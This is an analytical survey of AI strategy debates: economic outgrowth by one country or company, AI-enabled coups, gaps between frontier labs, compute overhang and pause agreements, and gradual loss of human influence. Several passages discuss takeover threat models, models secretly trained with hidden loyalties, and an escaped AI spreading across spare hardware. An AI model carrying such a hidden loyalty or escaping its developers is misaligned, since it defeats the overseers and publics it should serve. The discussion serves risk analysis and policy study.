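A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. A simple equation for this is:

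Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output and do not trade. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown two and a half times, and the larger economy's share is 86%. When the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth nearly this much.

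Trade makes the condition stricter because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled at least once a year would soon recover the loss.

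Copying is a more serious obstacle. A follower can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover, and OpenAI made its first reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of a model that is on sale. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable deals abroad. Many of the new machines would be built abroad in any case, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. Forethought concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It deliberately left out military responses. This is a large omission because countries that foresaw their own irrelevance would have a strong reason to act early.

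The same feat is much harder for a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else's combined, which is about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could double their number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. Forethought expected the first doublings to take about a year each. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years, giving rivals and governments plenty of time to respond. Forethought later judged monthly doublings more plausible for a company that had already gone through a software intelligence explosion.

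### Seizing power from inside

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a danger that depends much less on being ahead of rivals. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI can replace those people, a small group could seize a country without their consent.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Leaders of a government or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Somebody could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and that loyalty might pass to later models that it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

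A head of government who replaces soldiers with loyal AI does not need better AI than other countries have, because foreign rivals are not the ones who would stop a coup. An engineer who plants a secret loyalty needs only access to one model that the army or the government will later use. Plotters who rely on exclusive access to AI do need a lead, but over the people at home who would resist them. A lead of a few months might be enough if they act quickly.

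| Form of the concern | Lead needed over rival developers | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One project or its AI overpowers the world | Large, and kept while progress speeds up | Secrecy, and enough money to maintain it |
| One country or bloc outgrows the others | Enough to pass half of world output | Little copying, and no military response |
| One company outgrows the world | A monopoly on the most capable AI | Factories that multiply very fast, and no government intervention |
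| Leaders use openly loyal AI to seize their own country | None | AI replaces people who could refuse |
| An insider plants a secret loyalty | None, if important institutions use the model | Nobody detects it |
| A group uses AI that nobody else has | Perhaps a few months | Defenders of the state lack comparable AI |

Gradual progress and close competition are good reasons to doubt the first three forms of the concern, but they do little to prevent the others. A coup could even fill the gap in the argument about economic growth, because, as Forethought noted, a small group in full control of the United States could block the sales that would otherwise spread its technology. The plotters might then gain a decisive advantage over other countries through the coup, without needing one beforehand.

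A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. Plotters have to trust their AI with a great deal of power, and they cannot ask many people to check its work without exposing the plot. With so little oversight, a hidden flaw in the AI's goals would be more likely to go unnoticed.

### How close the rivals are

Comparisons of released models mostly support the people who expected rivals to stay close. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI had drawn level by 26 November (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases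 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark, which covers areas such as chip design, law and biology.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on the index, or four months. That is roughly two points a month. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead in November equaled about two and a half months of progress, and it lasted less than three weeks.

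Estimates of the open-weight lag vary with the models and skills compared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Mantell and Stewart. In July, UK AISI had estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders at the end of 2025, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

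These gaps could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This makes a lead by one country, which Christiano had always thought possible, more plausible than a lead by one company.

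### Models that stay inside

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) uses a chart from METR's study of Anthropic to compare the company's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The internal models led by about five points on average. If those points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, that lead adds another two and a half months to the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore have been closer to six months behind Anthropic's best model than to three. The comparison is less informative about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI also has unreleased models.

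Early access can be a commercial advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Astra had raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. However, Sottiaux was promoting his own company's product, and a team can reach a product deadline six months early without being six months ahead in capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes the agents' performance as uneven.

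Some companies may soon keep more of their AI models for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources and reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest models are too dangerous to release. According to Parekh's summary in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026), people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all.

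If that happens, rivals will no longer be able to learn from those models' outputs. Automated research could also reduce leaks. One reader of Forethought's essay argued that once AI systems do all the sensitive work, no human employee will know the secrets, and a foreign government cannot place a human spy in a company staffed by AI. With less information passing between projects, each would advance mainly through its own work.

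*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a school of thought that goes further. Its supporters expect that after AI takes over AI research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. This argument leaves out Kokotajlo's correction. If two companies automate their research in the same way and share nothing, the follower still reaches each level of capability the same number of months after the leader. Only the difference in capability at any given moment grows.

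That difference could still be dangerous. If a project keeps a lead of two and a half months while the field moves at ten times the ordinary pace, its lead equals about two years of ordinary progress. At a hundred times the pace, it equals about 21 years, not far short of Kokotajlo's 30. If most discoveries spread, the same lead stays equal to only a few months of ordinary progress, however fast the field moves. Secrecy therefore matters at least as much as the size of today's lead.

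A company's need for revenue limits how secret it can keep its models, as Christiano argued. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and their commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and about $750 billion. Neither company can pay for that computing power without selling AI. But each can sell one generation of models while it uses the next for research, which is roughly what both do now. If that is profitable enough, commercial pressure will not force them to release their best models.

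The forecast that rivals would stay close has held up so far, and it is still a reason to give less weight to a single company overpowering the world. That reason would be much weaker if most progress came from secret, automated research. It was never a good reason to neglect coups, because a coup can succeed even in a country whose AI companies are evenly matched.

Proposals to limit secrecy involve a trade-off between the risks of exclusive access and the risks of misuse. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first, and Brinton would allow companies to use only released models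 in their own research. A waiting period alone would slow the leader but leave its best model available to only a few people. A public release would end their exclusive access but give dangerous abilities to anyone who could get past the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar preferred to share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. That would make exclusive access less dangerous, but it would not reveal a secret loyalty built into the model that they all use.

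## Stockpiled computing power and the case against pausing

Amodei's suggested waiting period would slow AI developers for a few months, but some people want pauses that last for years. A common objection is that chips would keep improving and accumulating during a pause. Once it ended, developers could use them all at once, and AI might then advance faster than it would have without a pause. This is the best-known form of the worry about a compute overhang. OpenAI once gave a closely related worry as a reason to build advanced AI soon.

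### Three meanings of overhang

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) notes that people use "overhang" in many ways, and defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and no rule stopped them, mainly by training on more computing power. Suppose a company trains its best model on 10,000 chips but could get a million. Its next model could use a hundred times as much computing power as any model tested so far. Safety researchers would have had no models in between to study, although the jump would not count as a discontinuity, since anyone could have counted the chips.

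A second meaning concerns using the training chips to run copies of the finished model. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies. The reader also estimated that a model three times as large takes nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run, so its training chips could run 3,750 copies. The danger is that copies of a single new model could form a huge workforce overnight, or that an AI that escapes its developer could find plenty of hardware to run on. Either could happen without a pause, and without any copy being smarter than the model that people tested.

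The third meaning, which applies in the objection to pausing, is that chips accumulate because a rule stops developers from using them for larger models.

| Meaning of overhang | How it could cause harm | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| A developer could start a much bigger training run at once | The next model is far more capable than any that people have tested | Money and chips that developers hold back |
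| One trained model could run as a great many copies | A vast AI workforce appears suddenly, or an escaped AI spreads | Every extra chip that can run the model |
| Chips pile up during a pause | Progress afterwards is too fast for safety work, or a secret project catches up quickly | A longer pause and faster growth in chips |

Reducing one kind of overhang can make another worse. If developers train on every new chip as soon as they get it, they leave less room for a sudden larger run, but the same chips can later run more copies of a model. A cap on the size of training runs prevents larger models while it lasts but does not limit the number of copies.

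### OpenAI's argument for building AI soon

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was the company's term for AI that is generally smarter than humans.) Altman argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. He added that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. He expected an early arrival to make coordination easier, and also to make takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

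According to the argument against pausing, if the first human-level AI takes nearly all the computing power anyone can afford, its developers cannot scale it up much further until somebody makes more chips. If the same AI arrives ten years later, when chips are much cheaper, its developers can scale it up immediately.

Some readers found the claim confusing, because AI companies in 2023 could have spent far more on training than they did. If AGI had arrived that year, there would have been a large overhang in the first sense. So Altman's claim makes sense only as a comparison with later years, and only if unused capacity would otherwise have kept growing.

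Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, set out the fullest version of the case. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion, but they wanted critics to have a strong version to answer. Their argument has four parts:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
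3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

They agreed that a late and slow takeoff would be safer still if anyone could guarantee it, but they thought waiting might make a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field. All were Western, most took the risks of AI seriously, and their need for computing power made them easy to identify. Later there might be more companies, less caution and more Chinese competition. The supply of computing power might also jump because of a new chip technology, a surge in investment or the end of a ban on large training runs.

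The third part matters because acting on the argument means giving up time now. Researchers can learn more about dangerous AI when they can study something close to it, and regulators often act only once a problem is visible. One reader guessed that, if better hardware and better algorithms contribute equally to progress, a six-month pause would mean losing about three months later on. Such a pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten earlier months, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

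A critic replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the technology mostly determines its speed and companies mainly influence how soon it starts. The critic still thought speeding up could be the better bet, and gave illustrative odds. If alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they do not. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, the chance is 50% if they speed up and 5% if they do not. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is 25% with speeding up and 3% without.

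Nearly all of that advantage comes from the guess that speed improves the odds tenfold in the second world. If speed raised the odds only from 5% to 6%, the two policies would tie. Hadshar and Lintz listed the underlying disagreements, which include whether the overhang is growing or shrinking and whether anyone can slow AI down without enlarging the overhang.

### OpenAI's pursuit of chips

In February 2024, a year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion from the United Arab Emirates and other investors to make more AI chips. OpenAI disputed the multitrillion-dollar figure, according to Fortune (2024).

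The company's later plans were smaller. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would develop computing capacity worth $1.4 trillion and drawing 30 gigawatts of electricity (The Express Tribune, *Trillion-dollar vision for AI age*, 2025). A week later Fortune (2025) described the $1.4 trillion as already committed.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030, but the figure soon rose again. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported the first increase in July. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, a company presentation from the same month put the cost of computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion, though this total may include items that the February target left out. In August the company leased a single campus of 10 gigawatts,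 a third of the capacity it had announced in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

The day after the Wall Street Journal's report, Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) accused Altman of contradicting himself. If scarce computing power keeps takeoff slow, making it abundant should speed takeoff up and bring AGI closer. Even 1% of the reported $7 trillion would have nearly doubled the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. The article invited Altman to say whether he had changed his mind.

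Some readers defended him in an online discussion of the article. One argued that an overhang consists of *idle* chips. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see at once what the extra power does and can deal with faults as they appear. Ignoring AI while chips got cheaper would be the dangerous course. If the cost of computing power halved every two and a half years, it would fall by a factor of 256 in twenty years, and a $7 trillion project would cost $27 billion. Somebody would eventually try it without having learned anything from smaller projects.

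The best answer to this defence came from a reader who asked what was supposed to be limiting AI progress. Some advances that bring AGI closer cannot make takeoff slower. If all the technological progress of the next hundred years happened overnight, AGI might arrive tomorrow, and takeoff would take a day. A slow takeoff requires some input to remain scarce, so people who want one should speed up everything except that input. If the scarce input is chips, as Altman's essay implied, then chip production is what he should have least wanted to speed up.

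The defenders had a point about the first kind of overhang, since chips in constant use do not allow a sudden larger training run. But their argument does not apply to running copies of a model. A data centre that trains a model this year can run many copies of it next year, and 30 gigawatts of chips can run far more than one gigawatt can. Another defence was that the chips would have been built anyway, which may well be true, because OpenAI's rivals were also buying as many as they could. That would excuse the spending, but it would also mean OpenAI had little control over the overhang its strategy was meant to reduce.

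### The search for precedents

OpenAI would have had a better reason to worry less if history showed that overhangs rarely matter. At the end of 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for past examples of overhang in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer was that there were none.

Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that was then lifted completely. If the worry about stockpiled computing power is right, AI would then quickly catch up to where it would have been without the ban. He looked for other technologies whose steady progress was paused by an outside cause and then grew rapidly because their inputs had kept improving. He examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies and from the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' investigation of sudden jumps.

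Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to more urgent work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving, and the war produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Record-breaking cars were also a hobby with small budgets, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if more had depended on them.

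The graph for optical cables looked most like an overhang, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cable required three simultaneous design changes, when earlier generations had needed only one. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became much more efficient. He could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

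This evidence is weaker than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because only a technology that stopped for outside reasons and was then free to resume can test the idea. Heninger did not count these cases, and there were probably few. His result is good evidence that catch-up growth is uncommon, but weaker evidence about what would happen if governments paused a major technology and then lifted all restrictions.

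He offered three possible explanations for the lack of examples, which he described as speculative:

- *Bans rarely end completely.* The coalition that won a temporary ban can fight to extend it, and the industry that opposes it will have less money and influence by then. Even when a ban does end, some rules usually stay. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before it.
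- *Investors and researchers leave.* New technologies depend on hopes of future profit. A ban damages those hopes, and talented people who have moved to other fields are slow to return.
- *The input also slows down.* AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve them.

One objection is that AI may be unusual because computing power limits it so directly. Engineers had to design a new kind of car around the jet engine, but AI developers can often get a better model by running much the same method on more chips. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can make good use of a sudden abundance of chips. Stein-Perlman thought the result would fall somewhere between full catch-up and a return to the old pace. A very large training run should go better if a company has already done one a tenth of the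 size. A paused company also misses out on revenue, data and AI tools that would have helped it progress. OpenAI's apparent catch-up in pretraining in 2026 is a partial precedent at best, because the company had been held back by technical problems rather than a rule.

Heninger's third explanation also depends on what a pause forbids. If companies cannot train stronger models but can keep selling the ones they have, demand for chips may stay high. AI is now a much larger market than in 2023, so a pause that cut off this demand would hurt chip makers more, and one that allowed it would let a larger stockpile build up.

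Heninger concluded that an overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that nobody should treat it as the default outcome of a pause. This weakens the case that Hadshar and Lintz described. If a six-month pause takes away only half a month during takeoff, rather than three months, it is worthwhile even when a month during takeoff is worth ten months before it.

This evidence appeared shortly before the first reports of the $7 trillion plan, but it concerned growth after a pause and gave no reason to think that building more chips was safe. OpenAI has made no known dated statement withdrawing its 2023 argument, so its spending is the only sign that it gave the concern less weight. Hess reports that the increase in 2026 was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge in an intense competition for computing power. On this record, convenience explains OpenAI's change of course better than the evidence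 does. The company used the concern to argue for building AI quickly, but seems to have set it aside when it counted against buying chips.

### How growing computing power could undermine an agreement

Even without a burst of progress after a pause, extra chips could cause trouble *during* one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this danger for two rival countries that agree to stop improving their most capable AI but continue safety research. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

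In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. It progresses through its own research and by copying ideas from the leader. If it started cheating on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. Neither country's AI improves while both obey the agreement, so the gap between them stays the same. But a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap in less time, and one that starts two years into the pause needs less than six months.

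The other country has to discover the project and respond within that time. If inspections would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, and there are *w* months in which to respond, then:

chance of catching it in time = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A country that is caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Reaching that chance requires m × w to be at least 0.383, so halving the time to respond doubles the inspections needed.

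Inspections also cost money. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of *m*, they can afford a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 a month.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Inspection rate needed | Affordable at 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
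| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The limit comes at month 18.9, when a secret project needs about 6.9 months (0.383 / 0.056) to catch up. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of inspections would outweigh what they gain from the agreement.

The cost of monitoring strongly affects how long the agreement holds. At half the cost, the countries can afford twice as many inspections and need only about three and a half months to respond. The agreement then holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret project to catch up before it ends. At twice the cost, they would need nearly 14 months to respond, which is more than they have even on the first day, so the agreement could never begin. If a country needs two months to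 restart its own programme after it discovers cheating, the agreement holds only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Computing power that doubles every three months has the same effect.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides their values. In the main example, racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart it, so its threat to restart is not credible. The rivals' relative strength also matters. If the second country has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement is possible only if monitoring is cheaper than in the main example.

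The model also assumes that catching up is enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the main example, the leader would still reach the final level of AI first even if it did nothing about the cheating until the pause ended on schedule. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance to attack or threaten a rival. At the lowest inspection rate that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so deterrence does not require catching most cheats.

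Gan's most questionable assumption is that chips accumulate at the same rate whatever the agreement forbids. According to a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the six-month doubling time comes from the computing power used to train AI models since the early 2010s. Training runs grew partly because companies spent more on each one, so the total stock of chips need not grow as fast. If Heninger is right that a pause would reduce investment, the agreement would last longer than the model suggests. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the time to respond would not shrink.

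### What this means for pause proposals

An overhang matters much more after a long pause than after a short one. At Gan's growth rate, computing power increases by about 5% in two weeks, so halts as short as OpenAI's in 2026 create almost no overhang. A 90-day waiting period, the longest that Amodei suggested starting with, would add about 40%, enough to speed up research by a fifth. Over the five years of Plan A, computing power would grow about a thousandfold and research would become 32 times as fast. The overhang objection is therefore serious only against long pauses that don't also limit chips.

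A limit on chips would help with all three kinds of overhang. It may be easier to enforce than a limit on software, as one reader of Hadshar and Lintz pointed out, because chip production depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries. It would also restrict how many AIs could run at once, which a cap on training would not. Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts. If computing power then grew a thousandfold by 2040, it could run about a thousand times as many of these AIs, even if nobody trained a better one.

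An overhang from a pause causes rapid progress only if the limit on training disappears suddenly or developers evade it, so Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests that replace the ceiling when it ends. By the same reasoning, policies that slow AI by making computing power more expensive do not create an overhang.

In Gan's model, a pause is well worth it despite the growth in chips. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A one-year mutual pause lowers it to 27%, and a three-year pause to about 2%, because safety research continues throughout. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes its AI. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until it is complete, a two-year pause lowers the risk from 99% to 79%.

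The stockpile could even make the period after a pause safer. In Gan's companion paper, a developer at full speed spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. If it waits a year while its computing power quadruples, it can follow the same path at the same pace with one eighth of it, freeing another three eighths for safety research. But it would have to resist using the spare chips to go faster, and a developer with close rivals is unlikely to hold back unless a rule binds them all.

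## Gradual loss of human influence

People who expected AI to improve gradually saw a sudden takeoff, a treacherous turn and a single dominant project as less pressing. In a gradual loss of human influence, AI spreads through companies and governments over years, and people end up with little say over their future even though no single system seizes control. People who expect a fast takeoff can easily discount this failure, because they think AI would transform or destroy the world before the slow process got very far.

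### Measurement, competition and dependence

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very powerful kind of trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals. Police forces become better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and companies become better at making profits than at giving customers anything of value.

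At first people notice flaws in the measures and correct them. As the system gets too complicated for them to do this, they hand the corrections to AI, which pursues another measure. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a while.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) puts more weight on competition. In its main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and robotics until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that courts looking for harm to consumers find none. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human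 survival, they already depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

Critch retold the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and the ending was the same. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not remove the pressure on the others.

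In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and the state. They also make a stronger claim, that the process could happen even if every AI did what its designers intended. It goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxes, soldiers and some degree of consent, and a culture that ruined its members would not last long.
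2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more of this work, including making decisions.
3. People lose bargaining power. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers.
4. Each institution drifts. Companies have less reason to provide what people need, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI produces most of what people read and watch.
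5. Each drift makes the others harder to stop. Voters might ask the state to protect their incomes, for example, but companies that profit from replacing them can use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the fourth step, because their rulers can fund the state without much work from their citizens. This account doesn't require an AI that wants power at any step, unlike the second half of Christiano's essay, in which AIs seek influence for themselves and the end may come suddenly.

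Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the 2025 account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence slipping away organise, strike, vote and sometimes revolt, and their beliefs about AI affect what happens, much as a rumour can bankrupt a sound bank. This criticism of the fifth step is fair, but it applies less to the earlier accounts. Christiano expected populist movements for reform, though he thought they would be badly directed, and he expected some countries to slow AI down and then fall behind those that did not. Jedlička's point makes a smooth loss of influence less likely, but it does not make the outcome safe, since he expects the conflict to be disruptive.

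### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that humans could gradually lose influence if AIs reliably did what their users wanted at little extra cost. He argued that powerful people would ask their AIs what a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead to, and out of self-interest would choose something else if the answer was that every human would lose control. He was more worried that some people would use AI to take power from the rest.

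*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that humans would gradually lose power if AI were aligned, though Davidson called his notes very rough. People would lose their wages, but those who own capital would keep it, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax AIs' earnings. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, so they should be able to coordinate once truthful AI advisers warn them. Davidson guessed that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

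Kulveit and his co-authors gave several replies. One of them agreed that an aligned AI might help its user escape destructive competition, and said the main question was how much such coordination would cost. Another thought that organisations could not treat AI as a mere adviser, because if AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.

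Kulveit's own reply concerned whom the AI is aligned *to*, since companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they direct them. An AI loyal to a government might tell a citizen that the government needs radical reform but decline to help because its rules forbid destabilising the state. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud argued that ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly loyal.

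Formal power can outlast real power. British officials still act in the king's name, although kings stopped making the decisions long ago. But kings lost their power mostly through revolts and the threat of revolts, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual loss of influence.

One participant in the discussion doubted that loyal AI would make people wiser. An AI that helps someone avoid thinking about a problem is still loyal if that is what the person wants. If half of all decision-makers let AI advisers negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he knew of no good solution. A reader replied that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, was one. Corrigibility may work for a single AI and its overseer, but it is unclear whether a company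 that keeps its AI correctable could survive competition from one that does not.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people who stay in control lose resources once or continually. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. Group A hands everything to its AIs, while group B insists that its people stay in charge. If B loses a tenth of its resources once, it still has 47% of the total and keeps that share. If B's resources instead shrink by 5% relative to A's every time A's double, B's share falls to a third after 14 doublings and to 9% after 45. Greenblatt expected something like the one-time loss. The co-author who proposed a contest of this kind expected opportunities to trade safety for speed to persist, partly because checking that an AI is aligned may always take a lot of resources.

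Neither of them had data on this. The critics have the stronger argument about whether *everybody* would lose power, because nobody has explained convincingly why the most powerful people would let that happen if they had honest and capable advisers. They have shown much less about whether everyone else would keep power. Davidson himself found the mechanism much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a small elite without a coup. For most people, that outcome may differ little from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

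### What a fast takeoff would change

Christiano wrote in 2019 that his story assumes fairly broad use of AI, which becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to the classic takeover, although he thought the same basic problems would then arise inside an AI lab. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that faster change would be a good objection to the plausibility of the 2025 scenario. Mowshowitz thought other disasters could come earlier and more dramatically, but that the gradual loss of human influence would still threaten any world that survived them.

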